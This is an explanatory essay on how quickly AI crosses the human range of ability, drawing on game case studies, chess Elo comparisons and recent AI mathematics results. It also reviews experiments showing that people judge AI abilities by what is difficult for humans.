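AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people differ a great deal in ability, at least compared with the distance between the least able person and no ability at all. On almost any task, some people can't do it at all, and others range from there up to the world champion. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The entrants had all chosen to compete, so the gap between the winner and a typical adult must be wider still.

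Similar bodies don't guarantee similar performance either. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their legs, hearts and lungs have the same basic structure.

AI Impacts concedes that differences in training, or in qualities such as persistence, may explain much of the spread. A participant in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly argues that a thousand years ago the median person couldn't read or do arithmetic, and that schooling changed this without changing the brain. The role of training matters a lot for a claim about intelligence in general, but less than it seems to for a forecast about one task, since AI has to cover the distance between a beginner and a champion however the champion got there.

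The opening post of that discussion also argues that the median person is hopeless at tasks such as inventing general relativity or solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. Another participant pointed out that this is circular, because we picked those tasks knowing that only the very best humans can do them. The median person would fail at them however narrow the human range was. The post's author accepted the objection.

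The best evidence for a narrow range comes from a much older book, *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), by David Wechsler, the psychologist who later devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion, Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on capacities that have proper units, such as running speed, and found that the best were surprisingly often only two or three times as good as the worst. In the book's opening, quoted in a review, he describes how the gap between an Einstein and an "idiot" makes human abilities seem to vary almost without limit.

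A twofold range in basic capacities can still produce a tenfold range in results. Suppose a scientist's output depends on four skills that multiply together, such as choosing problems and spotting errors. Someone twice as good at each would produce sixteen times as much. In games, small differences in skill can have even larger effects. Chess uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at 2800. By the Elo formula, the beginner should expect about one point from 100,000 games, but a better player may need only a small advantage on each move to win nearly every time.

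Comparisons with animals have a similar problem. A participant in the LessWrong discussion found a study from the 1960s of how many attempts different subjects needed to learn to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best group of humans 138. By subtraction, the children were slightly closer to the best humans than to the monkeys. By division, they were much closer to the monkeys, who needed about twice as many attempts as the children, while the children needed more than five times as many as the best humans. (Small children are also an odd stand-in for the least able adults.)

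Alexander ran into the same difficulty with a measure that compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio, because a chimpanzee's score is five times a mouse's and a human's is three times a chimpanzee's. But the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger in points, at five compared with two. "Narrow" has no definite meaning until someone says which comparison is relevant to building AI.

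### Rocket cars and harmful mutations

Someone who expects AI to cross the human range quickly could argue that the crossing would take little effort, even if Einstein was vastly more able than the village idiot. If a few small changes to the brain account for the whole difference, engineers who have built an AI at the village idiot's level should need only a few small changes to reach Einstein's.

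Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, also rejects this version, using the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look almost identical, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, and an afternoon of repairs will make it fast because someone has already done nearly all the design work. Someone building a new car that isn't quite as fast as the slowest in the yard could need another two centuries of invention to make it fast. The similarity among the cars in the yard is therefore no reason to expect the new car to become fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

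The cleverest people may have better working copies of the same brain design rather than a better design. An engineer whose AI performs like a severely impaired person can't improve it by restoring an undamaged human brain design, because the engineer doesn't have one. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of dead people years ago, but that didn't mean it would soon surpass living people.

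Even if the brain's basic design were very hard to improve, harmful mutations could still make people differ in intelligence. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes the harmful ones. The number in the population settles where the two processes balance. If some of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence by an amount that depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence. AI Impacts compares this to a machine, which you can often make worse by breaking a random piece, though that doesn't mean you can improve it by adding one. The amount of variation therefore doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

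This is a good reason not to infer a quick crossing from the similarity of human brains, but it isn't a reason to expect a slow one. Some AI systems may be more like the car with the broken fuel tank. If too little computing power is all that holds them back, their builders could fix the problem by buying more chips. AI Impacts also notes that if people became much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, that would suggest that scaling up an intelligence greatly improves it.

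### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing when he first heard it. He then found AI Impacts' evidence convincing too, including its finding that AI took decades to get from mediocre to world-class play in several board games. He doubted that mutations could reconcile the two. Mutations explain why people vary, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein, so he tried other explanations.

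One possible explanation for the wide range of human chess ability is that most of the brain's power isn't available for tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one inside the game out of blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be using a powerful brain in the same roundabout way, while a master somehow uses more of it. This would make the human range wide at chess but narrow at tasks that brains evolved to do. Driving is a problem for the theory. It relies on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, so the range should be narrow. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

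AI may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall performance happens to fall within the human range. The self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any driver but could fail on icy roads. Alexander was still surprised that the average came out near human level so often. A reader of the post, replying to a related puzzle, suggested that we only hold contests between people and machines when both have a chance, and that nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. That probably explains some of the coincidence.

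Alexander's most radical suggestion is that Hofstadter's picture was right and humans vary enormously in intelligence. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans are so far above other animals on this scale that a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still much more intelligent than a chimpanzee. If AI takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and keeps improving at the same rate, it will reach the village idiot's after twelve and a half years and Einstein's after fifty, spending three quarters of those fifty years within the human range.

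The numbers are invented, so they show only that a wide human range is compatible with the village idiot being far cleverer than any chimpanzee. Alexander thought this explanation fitted the data best, but found it shocking. He also found it worrying, because if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so little time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He didn't think AI progress in 2017 looked like that, since each improvement in chess programs or self-driving cars took a lot of work.

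### The objection that there is no single scale

All of these pictures put minds on a line, which some critics think is the basic mistake. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compares the line to the old idea of an evolutionary ladder with humans on the top rung. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

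Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully for a similar view. They object to averaging test scores, and they extend this objection to intelligence as a whole because any weighting of all the possible goals and environments would be arbitrary. A single number is more useful for describing people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. That correlation is a fact about humans, so an AI that does well on an IQ test may still be bad at much of what a person with the same score can do.

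If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, AI as a whole has no single human level at which to stop, which undermines the expectation that it will stop there. AI passed people at arithmetic and chess in different decades, and it may pass them at counting mugs later still. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's point that chatbots already have some skills so far above ours that someone would have to dumb them down to match a normal person. Schneider warns that people who wait for a humanlike machine as the sign that superintelligence is coming may be caught off guard.

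The lack of a single scale of intelligence also weakens Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments. Without one, the village idiot and Einstein are neither close together nor far apart in general, and Bostrom's image of a train speeding past human level can't describe intelligence as a whole. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even an exponential curve of rising intelligence needs a quantity for its vertical axis. The claim that AI will quickly cross the human range therefore has to be assessed separately for each task, and it may be true of translation but false of driving.

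Even without a single scale of intelligence, we can sometimes say that one mind is better than another. If a machine beats every human at every task, it is more capable however we weight the tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the minds of language models may be, notes that an AI could be radically non-human and still be comparable with us in particular respects, such as planning or scientific ability. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding us in virtually all domains, which doesn't require combining the domains into one score.

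Kelly denies that any one machine will do this, but for a different reason. He thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. His evidence is that the two centuries since the industrial revolution have produced machines that can outrun or outlift anyone, but no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task. Trade-offs do constrain a brain, which has to fit in a skull and run on a few meals a day, but they constrain a computer less because its owner can make it bigger. For example, a chess program can share a machine with a calculator without playing any worse.

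Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep an advantage at some tasks as long as human brains and AI systems have different designs. That would rule out a machine that is better at everything, but it is no reason to think AI will stop at human level on the tasks where it has caught up.

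## How long AI took to cross the human range, and what happened next

AI Impacts has measured how long AI took to cross the human range on several tasks, including four games and one test of image classification. For each task, its researchers counted the years from when a machine first performed like a human beginner to when one first matched or beat a very good human. The five case studies in the table below date from 2020 and often rely on secondary sources such as Wikipedia. AI Impacts warns that several of the early dates are unreliable.

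| Task | Start | End | Time to cross | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program with a beginner's Elo rating, about 800 (1957) | Engine with a higher rating than any human has ever had (2006) | About 49 years | Best engine gained another 656 points by 2020 |
| Go | Programs better than human beginners (by 1987) | AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, and a later version beat that AlphaGo (2017) | Over 30 years | At least three more years of progress |
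| Draughts | Program probably at beginner level (about 1956) | Six draws with the world champion (1994) | About 38 years, at least 33 | Researchers found perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | Bots able to beat new players (1998) | 5–0 win over a strong professional (2018) | About 21 years | Top 0.15% of European players in 2019 |
| ImageNet image classification | Better than the median of five untrained people (2012) | Fewer errors than a trained person (2015) | 3 years | Slower improvement up to 2020 |

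The rows have very different end points. Only the chess row runs from a beginner to a machine clearly better than the best human on a common scale, and even that scale has problems.

### How each task went

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957 with what was apparently the first complete chess program. The program's rating of 800 comes from a chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it. AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006 rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. In 2006, the engine Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902. The human record was then Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen has since raised it to 2882.

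Machines gained about 2,100 points in those 49 years, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best engine had reached 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since Rybka. So on average machines improved about as fast after passing the best human as before, though averages over such long periods might not show a short pause.

In the same figures, the time machines took to cross the human range depends heavily on the skill level chosen as the start. Professional chess begins at a rating of roughly 2200. If machines had improved at a steady pace, they would have needed about 33 years to get from beginner to professional and only 16 more to pass the best human in history.

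The early records are worse for Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that programs were past beginner level by 1987, nearly twenty years after the first Go program. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to show who was better, so Grace also uses a version DeepMind revealed that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could have won just over 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half of its games against him.

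It is less clear when AI passed the best human at draughts. The program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. Tinsley then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without having won a game in the match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* concludes only that Chinook was close to the best player's level, not that it was superhuman. In 2007 a team led by Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position. No opponent can beat a program that plays this way, though it could still get better at exploiting weaker players' mistakes.

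StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft bots thought a bot could have beaten a new player then. It dates the end to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's main competition. Many observers complained that AlphaStar could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees that this was why it won.

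AlphaStar later played on the game's public European servers and placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That is roughly the top 135 players, and the best of them were still ahead of AlphaStar. StarCraft therefore belongs in the table as a slow climb to high professional level, and it provides no evidence about what happens above the human range.

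The fastest crossing took about three years, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program gets five guesses at what each picture shows and scores if one of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the untrained human level at 81%, the median score of five people (the researchers and a few friends). The program AlexNet passed that level in 2012 with about 85%. The paper sets the trained level at 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. A 2015 program scored 95.5%.

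The three-year figure covers less of the human range than the chess figure does. Few people take up sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do it after years of practice. Programs had also needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level. The slower progress after 2015 is hard to interpret, because a program that is wrong 4.5% of the time has little room to improve.

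### How far chess engines are above people

Elo ratings make it possible to compare the human range in chess with the distance machines have travelled beyond it. The formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

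Two players with equal ratings each expect half a point. A player with a 400-point advantage expects 1 / (1 + 10^−1), or about 0.91, which is ten points for every one the opponent gets. Another 400 points would multiply that ratio by ten.

The formula also converts a match score into a rating gap. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo beat the May version 89 to 11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. DeepMind announced the two results five months apart.

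For the median chess player, *Tidy Tuesday* (2025), an analysis of the International Chess Federation's August 2025 list, gives a rating of 1715 among 201,015 players. Carlsen, a former world champion, is still ranked first. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts him at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since 2010. Take the engine rating of 3558 from 2020 as the machine's level. The gaps are then:

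- 1,089 points between the median player and Carlsen. The median player should expect about 2 points from 1,000 games.
- 754 points between Carlsen and the engine. Carlsen should expect about 13 points from 1,000 games, which might mean 26 draws and no wins.

In rating points, the first gap is about 1.4 times the second. If we compared the ratios of expected scores, roughly 530 to 1 and 77 to 1, the first gap would look about seven times as large as the second. Rating points are the better measure here because they can be added. Someone who gains 50 points from studying openings and 50 from practising endgames has gained 100, while the ratios have to be multiplied.

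Either way, the gap between an ordinary tournament player and the best human is larger than the engines' lead over the best human in 2020. The full human range is wider still, because everybody on the federation's list plays rated games and the list leaves out ratings below 1400. A typical adult would be far below its median. This counts against the claim that the human range is narrow. But 754 points is also a large lead over the best human in a game that people have studied for centuries, and AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on chess performance.

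However, human and engine ratings come from different pools. Carlsen earned his rating against people, while the 3558 comes from a Swedish association that rates chess computers. An Elo rating measures strength only relative to other players in the same pool. If the association added 200 points to every engine's rating, the predicted results of games between engines would not change. Only games between people and engines can connect the two scales, and top players now seldom play serious games against engines.

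The comparison between engine and human ratings could easily be off by a hundred points or more. Even if the engine ratings were 200 points too high, Carlsen would expect to score only 4 points in 100 games. The date when engines passed humans is less certain, because Rybka was only 51 points above the human record in 2006. With engine ratings rising by 45 points a year, an error of 200 points would move the date by more than four years.

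### Mathematics since 2025

AI Impacts' case studies stop in 2020. The clearest crossing since then has been in mathematics, and it was much faster than those in board games. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that five years earlier, every AI system struggled with simple primary-school word problems.

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this didn't yet mean AI could do research, because Olympiad problems are hard puzzles with known answers.

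In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians thought the counterexample was the most significant AI result up to then. OpenAI surpassed it on October 6, when it released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

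One of the October papers, which probably needed far more computing than that, dealt with the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The undecided points all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Until October nobody had ruled out more than a sliver of the strip, and OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of it. On November 20, sixteen months after AI had matched the best school students, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

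Raw counts of solved problems can mislead, because some open problems are obscure. A website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the wave of AI results in 2026. People had solved some of those problems years earlier, but nobody had updated the list (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, deals with this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Nor did AI succeed mainly by searching for exceptions to conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

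djbinder calls the systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. That seems right for this task, since the problems had defeated every mathematician who tried them, though in some cases people and AI found the solution together. OpenAI's model also got nowhere with more than nine in ten of the problems it tried. Nobody else had solved those either, so its failures don't put it back within the human range. They do show that there is plenty left for a better system to achieve.

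Finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's work, and none of the figures above measure how well AI explains an idea or chooses a problem worth solving. In his post *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results. He expects some to follow once people understand the new ideas, and he wants human understanding to remain central.

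### Work where AI is still behind

AI still does worse than professionals at some other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

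When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, none met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two are almost level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to a professional.

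The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months. That is evidence against a levelling off, which someone who believes in a pause might see in these results. But AI hasn't yet matched professionals at such work, so neither test shows what happens after it does.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein side by side suggested that AI would get from one to the other quickly. In 2025 someone wrote on the social network X that the biggest lesson of recent years was that this picture was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and attributed the error partly to youthful idealism.

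He qualified this by saying that he had won a bet on the subject against one of his peers, and that the distance was still "less than 7%" of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

People who had followed the argument for years then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had given up. Some had always taken the picture to be about the space above Einstein, and couldn't see how language models were relevant to that. Yudkowsky clarified that he had been wrong about the time it takes to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't been talking about the space above Einstein.

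They also disagreed about how big the mistake was. His critics pointed to his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which he expected AI's abilities to jump over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By that standard, a crossing of several years is a serious error. His defenders answered that the debate was about AI much more advanced than any that existed in 2025, so the prediction had not yet been tested. They are right that it remains untested in that form, but a picture with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching leads people to expect a fast crossing whether or not the AI is redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky accepted that reading.

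Another defence was that language models had not entered the human range, and that their enormous knowledge made them look as capable as a person despite their limited intelligence. Others thought the models were below the village idiot in some ways and beyond Einstein in others, with an average that happened to look human. If either is right, the slow progress of language models neither refutes nor supports Yudkowsky's picture, and anyone who uses this defence has to say what kind of system would count as evidence.

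One participant thought it was too early to call the picture wrong, because models that could barely reason in late 2024 had won Olympiad gold eight months later and might reach Einstein's level within a couple of years. This was a good guess for mathematics. Counting from the 2024 models that Yudkowsky named, AI took about two years to get from the village idiot to the Riemann hypothesis. That is far longer than a few weeks, but far shorter than AI took to cross the human range in chess.

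### The ceiling, the pause and the quick crossing

The belief that AI will stop at human level has proved false for single tasks. Machines surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, and they now solve problems that the best mathematicians could not. Draughts does have a ceiling, but only because its rules allow either side to force a draw. The broader belief, that no single system will surpass the best people at nearly all intellectual work, has not been refuted, since AI still loses to freelancers on most projects.

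There is also evidence against a pause at human level, though from fewer tasks. Chess engines kept improving at the same average rate, and AlphaGo became much stronger within months of beating Ke Jie. In mathematics, AI went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis without visibly stopping at the level of a working mathematician. ImageNet is the only case in the table where progress slowed soon after the crossing, and the programs were running out of errors to correct. However, most of these tasks have clear rules or answers. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of its case studies, lists the four games and one medical task, detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. Progress might be different in work where good results are harder to tell from bad ones.

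The evidence that AI crosses the human range quickly is mixed. No task in the record matched Scott Alexander's imagined forecast, in which AI equals the average person on New Year's Day and Einstein the day after. AI took decades to cross the range in board games, though that doesn't mean its progress paused.

The later crossings look faster partly because slow crossings that began recently haven't finished yet. If AI reached beginner level at some task in 2012 and needs 49 years to cross the range, as it did in chess, the crossing will end in 2061 and can't appear in a table drawn up today, while a crossing that took three years can. Calendar time is also a poor measure of difficulty. A few researchers with slow computers worked on early chess programs, whereas the companies behind the 2026 results in mathematics spend billions of dollars a year. Mathematics may have taken less time than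 chess because far more people and computing power went into it, even if the distance from beginner to best was just as great.

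## Judging machines by the human pattern of ability

By late 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it still lost to freelancers on most projects and sometimes miscounted mugs. No person has that mix of abilities, since someone who can't add can't do calculus either. If we expect machines to follow the human pattern, a model that gets an easy sum wrong will seem far from doing anything difficult.

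There are two ways this kind of anthropomorphism could lead people to expect AI to stop at human level. They might take a failure at an easy task as a sign of low ability everywhere, and conclude that AI can't go much further. Or they might imagine a machine mind by imagining a person, and so never picture one far more capable than the best people. Researchers have tested parts of the first explanation quite thoroughly, but not the second.

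### Why people use humans as a model

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three things make people anthropomorphise something more. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, which depends partly on how humanlike the thing seems. The second is the wish to understand and predict what it will do. The third is the wish for company, which is stronger in lonely people. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising exaggerated claims about AGI, quotes their description of knowledge about humans as a "readily accessible base for induction about the properties of unknown agents".

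Chatbots are obvious candidates for anthropomorphism because they converse in ordinary language, and most users want to know what they can do but don't know how they work. The theory explains how strongly people anthropomorphise, but not whether doing so leads them to overrate or underrate the machine.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment on choices rather than abilities. Participants predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

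### An experiment with school mathematics

*Human Learning about AI*, by the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), reports the most detailed experiments on ability. It starts with a model of how we judge other people. In the model, each person has a single level of ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

Suppose a strong pupil gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 90% and 20%. The weak pupil is five times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question (10% against 2%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Failing an easy question is therefore stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Likewise, getting a hard question right is stronger evidence of high ability than getting an easy one right.

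Dreyfuss and Raux then add what they call projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If a question has a difficulty of 80 for humans and 20 for AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 will judge its difficulty for AI to be 50.

To test this, they needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict how well AI would do. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong online. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

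Each participant answered ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. A separate group made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned 5 cents for each question they answered correctly and could win another 10 cents for each estimate, with better odds if the estimate was accurate.

The 911 people who judged ChatGPT relied heavily on how hard the questions were for humans. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, they lowered their estimate by about 3 points, although ChatGPT's real success rate barely changed. They gave it roughly a 90% chance on the easiest questions, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. The 222 people who judged a human lowered their estimates about twice as steeply. This difference may come mostly from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than from people applying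 the human pattern only halfway to ChatGPT. The tenth of the second group who were most optimistic about humans lowered their estimates at almost the same rate as the people judging ChatGPT.

In the next part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance on a hard question, saw whether it had got a different question right or wrong, and then revised their estimate for up to 30 cents. As the model predicts, they lost more confidence when ChatGPT had failed an easy question than when it had failed a hard one (an estimated difference of roughly 5 percentage points), and gained more when it had got a hard question right than an easy one (roughly 13 points). But even after it failed an easy question, people didn't conclude that ChatGPT was hopeless.

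### Morgan, the black box and the parenting chatbot

In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, full projection leads to an all-or-nothing choice however much evidence people see, not just after a single answer. If AI does better than people at one kind of task, someone who projects fully infers that it has more ability and so must be better at the other kind too.

They tested this with two sets of mathematics questions. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw each result. Then they chose who would answer a final batch of each kind.

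Half of them worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The others worked with a "black box", which the instructions described in neutral language. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of question, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer people chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

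These figures come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less all-out use of the black box, but people didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which questions were hard for humans, so they told the 117 which set was at grade-school level and which was at high-school level.

They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children on the website ParentData. Dewey picks the closest match from a set of answers that people have checked, so it usually errs by giving good advice on the wrong question. When asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

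In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers were mistakes a reasonable person might make, and for the rest they were stranger. The strange mistakes reduced confidence in Dewey by 80% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a list of articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, or about 6 people and 15, so the result for actual use is fragile.

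### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles, a much wider range than school mathematics or Dewey's one job. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate.

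For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other at all. This counts against the idea that one silly mistake makes people expect a machine to fail at everything. To study the cases where beliefs did change, the researchers trained a program to pick out pairs where this was more likely, and they eventually collected 18,972 judgments. For new pairs, the program predicted that a wrong answer would have, on average, a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about the other question, against 32% for a right answer. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would.

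Vafa and colleagues also checked whether such beliefs lead people to use a model where it works. If people relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 did best of eight models. If they relied on it only when they were 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, though by a tiny margin. The problem at that threshold was overconfidence. For example, people who saw another model, Llama-2, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

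Other studies also find that people judge an AI system as a whole. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Someone who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 or 4 points more. Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified.

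The newest test of easy mistakes, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), gave a different result. In the study, 577 Americans saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, with the mistakes either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent prize for each success.

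More mistakes led to lower bids, from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. But people who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw it fail at complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear difference, partly because of the results of Dreyfuss and Raux. They found one in a questionnaire on how useful people expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, they also found a large effect on bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

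One explanation is that the pattern was easy to spot, because participants saw ten diagrams in order of difficulty rather than a single answer. Anyone who noticed that the tool failed only at simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. People may judge what is difficult for a machine by what is difficult for humans mainly when they have little other information about the machine.

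### Whether projection is a mistake

Calling something a cognitive bias requires a standard of correctness. In the mathematics experiment, the standard was ChatGPT's actual results, and people's estimates were wrong in a predictable way. Dreyfuss and Raux still decline to call projection a bias. A typical user knows very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so starting from what is hard for people may be entirely reasonable. Someone who ignored human difficulty would avoid the error but might take much longer to learn what the machine can do.

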